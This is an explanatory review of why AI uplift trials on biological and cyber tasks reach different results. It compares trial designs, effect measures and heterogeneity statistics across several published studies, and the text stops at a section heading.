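# Why AI Biological and Cyber Uplift Trials Reach Different Results

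## What uplift trials measure and how far their results differ

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers compare participants who work with the model to participants who work without it. They call the change in performance uplift and measure it against a stated alternative, usually the ordinary internet. In biosecurity and cybersecurity, the task stands in for part of an attack, such as drafting a plan, answering expert-level questions, carrying out a laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated computer system. The models are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Similar trials exist in education, medicine and software engineering. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and discussed 16 studies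 from several fields. The studies ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

Results differ widely across the biological and cyber trials, as two biology papers from February 2026 show. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave 57 novices questions and coding problems to work on by computer ("in silico") rather than at the laboratory bench. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16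 times more accurate than those without it.

The two trials had broadly similar designs, but one measured a fourfold gain from LLM access and the other measured no gain on its main outcome. Both recruited novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field, although their exact criteria differed. Both provided leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In both, the comparison group could use the internet but not LLMs.

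### The parts of a trial

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the model. Without it, more able or motivated people might end up in one group, and their better results would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to have the models and 76 to have the internet alone. Some trials don't randomly assign every participant. Zhang and colleagues had ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds alternate between working with and without AI from task to task, so that each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it.

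The group with the model is the treatment arm, and the comparison group is the control arm. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), half of 50 biology experts and half of 50 students could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The control arm sets the baseline, and the same model can show more uplift against a weaker baseline. Control arms are usually given the internet because, as Anthropic puts it, the usefulness of AI should be compared with the most accessible alternative.

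The endpoint is the outcome a trial counts. Hong and colleagues' main endpoint, registered before the participants began, was the completion of three linked laboratory tasks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the research organisation RAND, used a softer endpoint, expert ratings of written attack plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Different endpoints can give different results even within one trial. Hong and colleagues saw no gain in completed sequences, but when they broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate than the control arm on 21 of them.

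An effect size expresses the gap between a trial's arms as a single number, which can be calculated in several ways. In Active Site's cell-culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Subtracting these rates gives a risk difference of 13.5 percentage points, and dividing them gives a risk ratio of 1.25. Dividing the odds, which are successes per failure, gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. The distinction matters for Zhang and colleagues' headline result of "4.16 times" because the interval printed beside it is an odds-ratio interval. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times.

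A moderator is a feature that the size of the effect varies with, and technical training may be one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants worked through attack chains, which are sequences of linked steps in a simulated cyberattack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 percentage points among technically trained participants. The team calls this limited evidence. Hong and colleagues looked for moderators of success in cell culture, including earlier biology experience and earlier use of LLMs, and detected none. These are all traits of individuals, but the candidate moderators across trials are features of the whole experiment, such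 as the model, the task or the time limit.

Heterogeneity means differences between trials' true effects, beyond what chance would produce. Small trials' results vary even when their true effects are the same. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked at a laboratory bench. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, against one of the five without. If those shares were the true success rates, AI would triple a novice's chances, yet about one in seven repeats of the trial at the same size would still show no advantage for the AI group. Only variation beyond what chance would produce needs to be explained by differences in tasks, people or models.

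### The main trials side by side

The remaining entries in the table below come from two developers. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon collected attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. They counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. The radiological plans met this standard, but no biological measure did.

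In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The treatment arm used the model without its safeguards, the refusal training and filters meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. The online primer *Claude 4* puts the average scores at 63% with the model and 25% without. Gupta and colleagues list a smaller gain, 1.70 times, for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. They also list an eight-person laboratory trial, with no time limit given, in which Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. For a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report, gives mean scores on a virology task that range from 0.27 in the control arm to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model, which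 can carry out steps by itself.

In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. "History" marks trials of 2023 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

| Who ran it, and year | Field | Participants | Model | Task | Time allowed | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
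| Mouton and colleagues, RAND, 2024 (history) | Biology | 15 teams, mostly of researchers with mixed expertise | Two unnamed models | Written attack plan | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours a person | Across the 12 main teams, plans scored 0.22 points lower with AI on a 9-point scale; p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, 2024 (history) | Biology | 50 experts with PhDs, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers to five research tasks | Five hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10; not significant |
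| Anthropic, 2025 | Biology | 8 to 10 contractors a group | Claude Opus 4 | Written acquisition plan | Up to two days | 63% with AI, 25% without: 2.53 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biology | 8 people | Claude | Laboratory work | Not listed | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, Los Alamos, 2025 | Biology | 10 employees new to laboratory work | OpenAI's o1 | Laboratory procedure in three stages | About three days, with a second attempt | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
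| Hong and colleagues, Active Site, 2026 | Biology | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from three developers | Linked laboratory tasks | 39 sessions of four hours | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Biology | 57 novices | Several mid-2025 models | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks | 1.5 to 13 hours a task | Odds ratio 4.16; accuracy about 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
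| Aguirre and colleagues, RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber | 157 novices and technical users | Several, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Three simulated attack chains | Trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 | Gains in completing a chain mostly not significant |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon, 2026 | Biology arm of a wider trial | 139 people with some college biology | Unnamed pre-release model | Written attack plan | Six hours, plus four for one group | No material uplift in biology |

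The last column mixes points on a scale, shares of people and ratios, so readers cannot use it to rank the results. A harder problem is that neighbouring trials rarely differ in only one respect. Zhang and colleagues gave people hours at a screen, while Hong and colleagues gave them weeks at a laboratory bench, so comparing their results cannot by itself separate the effect of the task from the effect of the time. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2024 when it compared its own mild gains with RAND's null result. Its possible explanations were a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse the experts' questions, a larger sample, a different scoring scheme, the use of individuals instead of teams, and much shorter sessions. No analysis of two trials with at least five differences between them could have identified which one was responsible.

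Summaries of this literature also need checking against the original reports. Gupta and colleagues write that RAND tested GPT-4, but Mouton and colleagues do not name their models. Gupta and colleagues also write that Anthropic's 2024 assessment lacked a control group, but their own appendix lists it as a controlled trial with three arms. The original reports contain errors too. Romero-Severson and colleagues state that three of the five people in the control arm had succeeded after two attempts, but they report only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second. In this ten-person trial, counting three successes instead of two raises the control arm's success rate from 40% to 60%.

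The set of published studies is also incomplete. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy.

### Why the spread matters

Developers already use these results in release decisions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level of uplift that would require stricter protections, and its trial measured 2.53. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company as saying that it applied the stricter protections as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the risk. That caution was reasonable, since each average had a margin of 13 percentage points and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 if both were at their extremes. Amazon trained its model further after the radiological result and retested it before wider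 release. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. For the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, urged the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

Governments also have an interest in these trials. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND cyber trial. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations.

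A single average of the trials' results could easily mislead. In the two trials of February 2026, Hong and colleagues found a success ratio of about 0.8 on their main endpoint, and Zhang and colleagues found one of about 3.4 on questions. With equal weight, the geometric average is about 1.6. An official who relied on that figure would underrate the problem if worried about written guidance, and might overrate it if worried about bench work. The bench work result is uncertain because so few people completed the sequence at Active Site. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio there runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which leaves room for a real gain of 1.6 times or for a real loss.

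## How much of the spread comes from chance and from the choice of measure

Two trials can report very different results even if AI helped their participants equally. Researchers can express the same change in success rates as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio, and the ratios in particular depend on how many people succeed without AI. Chance also strongly affects the results when only a few people finish a task.

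### Three sizes for one effect

The risk difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio all compare the control arm's success rate, p₀, with the treatment arm's. "Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the chance of success. How much the three measures differ depends on p₀.

In the table below, the odds ratio is always 4 and only the control arm's success rate changes. If that rate is 5%, for example, the odds of success are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 19, or 4 successes in every 23 attempts, so the treatment arm's success rate is 17.4%.

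| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 points | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 points | 1.1 | 0.27 |

The baseline success rate at which AI helps most depends on the measure. The risk ratio is highest where almost nobody succeeds without AI, the gain in percentage points is largest where 50% do, and the share of failures avoided is largest where 90% do.

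Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) write that no measure is best for every purpose. Their chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, is part of the handbook published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They generally recommend risk ratios or odds ratios for combining studies, because in medical data these vary less from study to study than risk differences do. They also warn that the odds ratio is the hardest measure to understand, and that many published papers misread odds ratios as risk ratios.

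The accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report confirm that their headline "4.16 times" is an odds ratio, though it is easy to misread as a risk ratio. From a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy to 18.0%, which fits the "over 17%" they report, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would raise it to 20.8%.

The choice of measure also changes which of that trial's results looks larger. On a test of virology troubleshooting, mean scores were 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about handling human pathogens, they were 10.4% and 41.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the second gap "even larger", which is true in percentage points (31 against 23) but not as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4).

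Interpreting a risk difference also requires a baseline. In a post about Active Site's trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that one benefit of the trial was to establish how well novices do unaided, which had been a major point of disagreement. METR imagines a future trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points. That gain would more than triple the 6.6% rate at which Active Site's control arm finished the core sequence, but would raise the 55.3% success rate at cell culture by only about a quarter.

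### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost no one in either arm succeeds. On one of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks, both arms scored zero. That could happen whether AI was useless or brought people most of the way to an answer. Deeks and colleagues note that studies with no successes in either arm provide no information about a risk ratio or an odds ratio.

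Only nine of the 153 people in Active Site's trial completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. If one more person had finished in the AI arm and one fewer in the control arm, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79, and AI would have appeared to help rather than hurt.

Strict marking can also push scores towards the bottom of the scale. In three of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, participants had to pick out all the correct statements from a list. The researchers also scored these answers by edit distance, the number of choices that would have to be added or removed to correct the answer. The AI arm did better on this measure too, at every checkpoint. Strict marking therefore did not create the advantage, although a more lenient score with a higher baseline could well have given a smaller ratio.

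A ceiling effect is the opposite problem. No success rate can exceed 100%, so a risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate. In Active Site's cell-culture task, that limit was 1.81. Even if every participant with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been about half the one that Zhang and colleagues found for accuracy. The same limit applies to thresholds stated as ratios. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the control group's average of 25% allowed a ratio of up to 4, above the company's threshold of 2.8. With a control group averaging 36% or more, no model could have reached the threshold. Odds ratios have no such limit, which is a good reason to use them when baselines differ this much.

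### Different answers from one trial

The result of Active Site's trial depends on the endpoint. The control arm did slightly better on the core sequence, but the AI arm did better on cell culture, one of the three tasks in that sequence. Hong and colleagues had also registered a milestone for each task, which marked partial success. In an RNA-measurement task outside the core sequence, 18.2% of the AI arm reached the milestone, compared with 9.2% of the control arm. In the last core task, the two arms were level at about 13%. The risk ratio ranges from 0.79 to nearly 2 across these endpoints, even though the people, models and laboratory were the same.

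The result is different when measured by speed. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also modelled how far each participant got through the steps of each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. The AI group led on 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people repeatedly.

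Even the result on the main endpoint depends on the analysis. The raw risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79. Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in individual skill. It estimates a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability under the model) from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from tasks that more people completed, most of which favoured AI. Pooling is a sensible way to handle only nine completions, but the team chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

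Low completion rates also reduced the trial's power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core sequence, an odds ratio of 2.9, and recruited enough people to detect that difference with 90% power. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but a similar odds ratio of 2.7. With the observed baseline of 6.6%, the researchers calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

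A non-significant result under these conditions is weak evidence against a modest benefit and stronger evidence against a very large one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect on the core sequence, along with modest positive signs on individual tasks.

### Is chance enough to explain the gap?

Meta-analysts, who combine results across studies, have a standard test for this question. They first put the trials' results on one scale, usually the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, where zero means no effect and doubling the odds is as far from zero as halving them.

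Each estimate also needs a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. For a trial that counts successes, the standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a to d are the counts of successes and failures in each arm. In Active Site's core sequence, 4 people succeeded and 73 failed with AI, while 5 succeeded and 71 failed without it. The log odds ratio is −0.25 and its standard error is 0.69. For Zhang and colleagues, the log odds ratio is 1.43 and its standard error is about 0.24, calculated by taking the logarithms of the ends of the published interval (2.63 and 6.87) and dividing the difference by 3.92.

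The test statistic, Cochran's Q, measures how far the estimates lie from their weighted average:

Q = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the estimate from trial i, wᵢ is its weight (1 divided by the squared standard error, so more precise trials count for more) and ȳ is the weighted average. The weights are 16.7 for Zhang and colleagues' result and 2.1 for Active Site's, so the average, 1.24, is much closer to the first. The squared distances from the average, multiplied by their weights, are 0.6 and 4.6, which add up to a Q of about 5.2.

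If all k trials had the same true effect, Q would average k − 1, which is 1 for two trials, and two such trials would give a Q of 5.2 or more about 2% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between these two results, even though their 95% intervals for the odds ratio overlap slightly (Active Site's runs from 0.20 to 3.0, and Zhang and colleagues' starts at 2.63).

Two further statistics describe the variation that chance does not explain. I² is the share of the observed variation due to real differences between trials:

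I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For these two trials it is 4.2 / 5.2, or 81%. The between-trial variance, τ², measures the size of those differences. A common estimate, which Cochrane teaches in its workshops, divides the excess of Q over k − 1 by a quantity calculated from the weights:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

This gives a τ² of 4.2 / 3.7, or about 1.14. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues point out that τ² is hard to interpret and that its square root, τ, is more useful because it is the standard deviation of the true effects. Here τ is 1.07, so a trial whose true effect lay one standard deviation above the average would have an odds ratio 2.9 times the average one.

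The analysis above used Active Site's main endpoint. The next table repeats the calculation with the trial's other endpoints, each compared with the same result from Zhang and colleagues. The success rates are either published by Hong and colleagues or calculated from their published figures by simple arithmetic. With two trials, Q is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 3.84.

| Active Site endpoint | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio | Q | I² | τ |
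|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.78 | 5.2 | 81% | 1.07 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.30 | 6.1 | 84% | 0.75 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.79 | 4.1 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.35 | 1.5 | 31% | 0.22 |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 10.7 | 91% | 1.10 |
| Last core task | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.65 | 3.1 | 68% | 0.54 |
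| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.65 | 2.1 | 52% | 0.47 |

Whether the two trials appear to disagree depends on the measure an analyst chooses. They clearly disagree on DNA assembly but show no significant disagreement on RNA measurement. The gap between their log odds ratios is 1.68 for the core sequence and half that, 0.84, for cell culture, even though the help participants got from AI is the same in both comparisons. The gap is smallest when the cell culture analysis includes only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. That comparison is less trustworthy because the people who dropped out may differ between arms, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are comparable.

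Between the core sequence and cell culture, I² falls only from 81% to 76%, although τ halves. The cell-culture estimate has a much smaller standard error (0.34 instead of 0.69), so chance adds less variation and real differences still make up a large share of a smaller total. τ is therefore the better measure of how much the trials differ.

### How far to trust these figures

Two trials are far too few to estimate τ with any precision. The core-sequence result and Zhang and colleagues' result differ by 1.68. For any given τ, the variance of this gap is the sum of the two squared standard errors plus 2τ². The 95% interval for τ contains every value for which a gap of 1.68 would be neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small, and it runs from 0.10 to about 38. A τ of 38 would allow odds ratios that could not occur in practice, so the data effectively set no upper limit. The matching interval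 for I² runs from 4% to almost 100%.

More trials would help, but the problem persists well beyond two. *Fixed-effects model* (2020) warns that most methods struggle to estimate τ² reliably from few studies. *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2014) reports that the 95% interval for I² in Cochrane's medical reviews typically runs from zero to about 60%. It also calculates that seven studies with identical true effects would still produce an average I² of about 12%. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* suggests particular caution with fewer than about ten trials. Cochrane's training material adds that Q has low power when studies are few or small, so a non-significant result does not show that the trials agree.

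Adding a single small trial can change the result of the heterogeneity test. The first attempts in the ten-person study at Los Alamos give an odds ratio of 6, with an interval from about 0.35 to 100, which is too imprecise to be of much use by itself. But adding it to the core-sequence result and Zhang and colleagues' result raises Q only to 5.4, while the value expected from chance alone rises from 1 to 2. I² drops from 81% to 63%, and the test is no longer significant (p = 0.07).

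The standard error for Zhang and colleagues' result may also be too small. Ten people answered all the questions in six of the eight task sets, and answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so hundreds of answers from ten people carry less information than the same number from hundreds of people. The published interval is right only if the statistical model fully allowed for this. If the true standard error were twice as large, Q would fall to 3.9 for the core sequence, which is barely significant, and to 2.0 for cell culture. The units also differ, as Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio concerns mostly single answers, while Active Site's concerns people who completed weeks of work.

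Selection is also a problem, because these two trials attract attention for their conflicting results. Nine trials form 36 possible pairs, and the difference within the pair that disagrees most will often look significant even if every true effect is the same. The 2% probability for the core sequence would be convincing only if someone had picked the pair before seeing the results. Given these problems, a real difference between the two trials is still likely, but its size is almost unknown.

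### Results without a common scale

Most of the other trials cannot be used in this calculation as published. Several report scores from graders, which should not be converted into odds because a score of 63% does not mean that 63% of people succeeded. Ratios of scores also depend on where the scale starts. On RAND's scale from 1 to 9, a plan rated 4 has twice the score of a plan rated 2. If the same nine grades were numbered from 0 to 8, those plans would score 3 and 1, and the ratio would be 3.

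To compare scores measured in different units, analysts usually divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores vary. With some assumptions, they can convert the result into an approximate log odds ratio. But they need the standard deviation, or other figures from which to calculate it. RAND's difference of 0.22 points with p = 0.64 implies a standard error of about half a point, from which an analyst can calculate the standard deviation using the number of teams in each arm. A ratio of averages alone doesn't provide enough information to do this.

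Gupta and colleagues, who compared the statistical methods of earlier trials, classify the analysis of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial as descriptive, consisting of uplift ratios. They list no statistics for Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial. Each average in the Claude Opus 4 trial has a margin of 13 points, but an analyst could use it only after establishing whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. With eight to ten people in a group, a standard deviation of 13 points would imply a standard error of about 4, giving the trial roughly nine times the weight it would have if 13 points were the standard error.

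Better reporting would solve much of this with little extra work. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for developers' chemical and biological evaluations that includes measures of uncertainty as well as averages. They wrote it mainly for benchmarks, which test models without human participants, but they say the value of Anthropic's trial may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinise its methods. If uplift trials reported the number of people, the average and the standard deviation in each arm, readers could put most graded scores on a common scale.

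## The task: questions, written plans and laboratory work

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two biology trials of February 2026, and the most obvious other explanation is the difference in tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked novices for answers and computer code, while Hong and colleagues asked them to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. A language model can write an answer by itself but cannot do laboratory work. If AI helps people less as tasks get closer to a real operation, both results could be right, and officials should give less weight to gains in answering questions when they estimate the risk of an attack.

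The table below orders the biological tasks by their distance from a real operation.

| Task | What it demands beyond the task above it | Why AI might help less |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions | (Starting point: knowledge and reasoning about a problem that someone else has defined) | Little reason, since the model can often supply the whole answer |
| Computer-based design | Several steps, software tools and files that must work together | One wrong step can spoil the result, although software often shows the error at once |
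| Written plans | Choosing an approach and covering every stage | The person must know what to ask, and mistakes stay hidden until an expert grades the plan |
| Separate laboratory procedures | Hand skills, equipment, physical materials and waiting for results | The model has only what the person describes or photographs, and a failure can cost days |
| A whole workflow | Success at every procedure, each using the products of earlier ones | A very hard procedure that AI does not make easier keeps the completion rate low |

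The order is approximate because a written attack plan covers more of an operation than a single laboratory procedure, but participants don't have to show that the plan works.

### Questions and computer-based design

Six of Zhang and colleagues' eight benchmarks consisted of questions. Ten people, including graduates in English, film and psychology, worked through these over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, typically on a single coding task.

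Novices with AI outscored those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. The next table compares them with other groups on five of the question sets.

| Question set | Novices with AI | Other scores on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Handling human pathogens | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% on average |
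| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| Practical research questions (LAB-Bench) | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
| Very hard general questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1%, models alone 10.7% on average |

On most benchmarks, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models. On molecular biology methods, the models alone scored almost twice as high as novices using them. Much of the uplift on questions therefore seems to come from the model's own ability, some of which is lost when a person selects and edits the answers. About 80% of participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at least once, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that many submitted answers contained text written by a model. They also report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. In laboratory work, participants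 cannot submit a model's answer in place of doing the work themselves.

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception, but the evidence for it is weak. The set had only 18 questions, with one participant for each, and the team stopped collecting answers early because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but they were also allowed more time. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the sets listed above and four hours on Humanity's Last Exam.

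Participants were overconfident both with and without AI. Answers they were completely confident in scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake loses one mark on a test but can ruin days of laboratory work.

The coding tasks are closer to real work because the parts of a solution have to fit together. AI made the largest difference on a DNA-design task, where average scores were 77.8% with it and 16.7% without it. It also helped people program a laboratory robot, but made no significant difference on a long virology design task for which both groups received the key research paper. AI can therefore help a lot with multi-step work, at least when that work is done on a computer.

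Someone has to collect information before such work can move into a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on the benchmark with the robot task, describes a trial with a real robot. Models had already written valid instructions for the robot in computer tests. For the physical experiment, a human assistant photographed the robot's equipment and told the model where each material was, and the model worked out the quantities. A novice working alone in the assistant's place would have to know which of these facts matter and report them correctly.

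### Written plans

Writing a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is a fairly narrow planning task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a leading model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten and considers those scoring below five infeasible because they lack an essential part. Its researchers also tested selected AI-generated protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

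This odds ratio is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for questions. It could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%, depending on the baseline.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon set a much broader task. They recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (the group sizes in their results add up to 531). Each plan had to cover several stages, from acquiring resources to avoiding detection. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chances of success, without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

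The design separates two ways AI might help. One group wrote a plan with the model, a second wrote one with the internet alone, and a third wrote one without the model and then revised it with the model on another day. Gupta and colleagues call the benefit to people starting from nothing "generative uplift" and to those improving an existing plan "revisionist uplift". They confirmed material uplift, which required both kinds, only for radiological plans.

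In at least one domain, the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on writing plans and on revising them. Revising chemical plans with the model improved their operational side but not their technical quality. A trial that tested only writing or only revising could have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

In the test of revision, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the third group's improvement may have come from the extra hours on the second day rather than from AI. Requiring both kinds of gain somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of extra time for an effect of AI. It is also a strict standard, so a domain classed as having no material uplift may still have had a smaller gain or only one kind of gain.

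Good instructions from a model did not guarantee better plans. Experts judged the model's instructions to be at or above expert level for 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. Experts gave the instructions that rating for 19% of the biological plans, the lowest share of the four domains.

Differences in scope may explain part of the contrast between Amazon's biological result and AISI's. A model can write most of a technical protocol. An attack plan also depends on money, equipment and the chance of being caught, so a better technical section might barely change an expert's view of the whole plan. The two trials also used different models and standards of success, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. Across all trials of written work alone, results have ranged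 from no significant gain, at RAND and OpenAI with 2023 models, to a ratio of 2.53 at Anthropic. This covers most of the range found across all the trials.

Nobody carried out Amazon's plans, so the grades are expert predictions. A plan that reads well might still fail in the laboratory.

### Laboratory procedures

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire by doing experiments. Examples include keeping samples sterile and recognising healthy cells by eye. Many researchers have regarded the need for it as a barrier that written advice cannot remove. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is weaker than it sounds because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

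The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos is the smallest test of the question with published results for each stage. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked participants to make bacteria take up a gene and produce a harmless protein. On the first day, all five people with AI succeeded, as did four of the five without it. On the second day, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the remaining four without it. Everyone who reached the third day finished. The gap between the groups on the first attempt therefore comes from one stage and a few people.

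The pilot also shows that a model can give wrong instructions for equipment. In preparatory work, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could exchange speech and video. It often told them to press a red button on devices that had none. OpenAI's o1, the text-based model used in the main pilot, seemed to resolve this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Experts helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt, so the success rates are higher than novices would have achieved without expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to separate the groups well. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, but nearly everyone with AI may also fail a task that hard, as happened with the core sequence in the Active Site trial. Their other suggestion, dividing the work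 into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, addresses this problem because every participant then provides evidence about every segment.

AISI has reported more positive laboratory results, but only in general terms. In its internal studies, novices with access to an LLM could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without success rates for people with and without AI, these results do not establish uplift. The link between use and success could also exist because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

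Anthropic got different results from a laboratory experiment and a written planning trial. It saw no evidence of uplift in the laboratory experiment, which a Brazilian news report, Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), dates to 2024. In the later planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer errors that the graders considered important. Anthropic had also changed the model between the trials, so the task may not be the reason for the different results.

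### The eight-week laboratory trial

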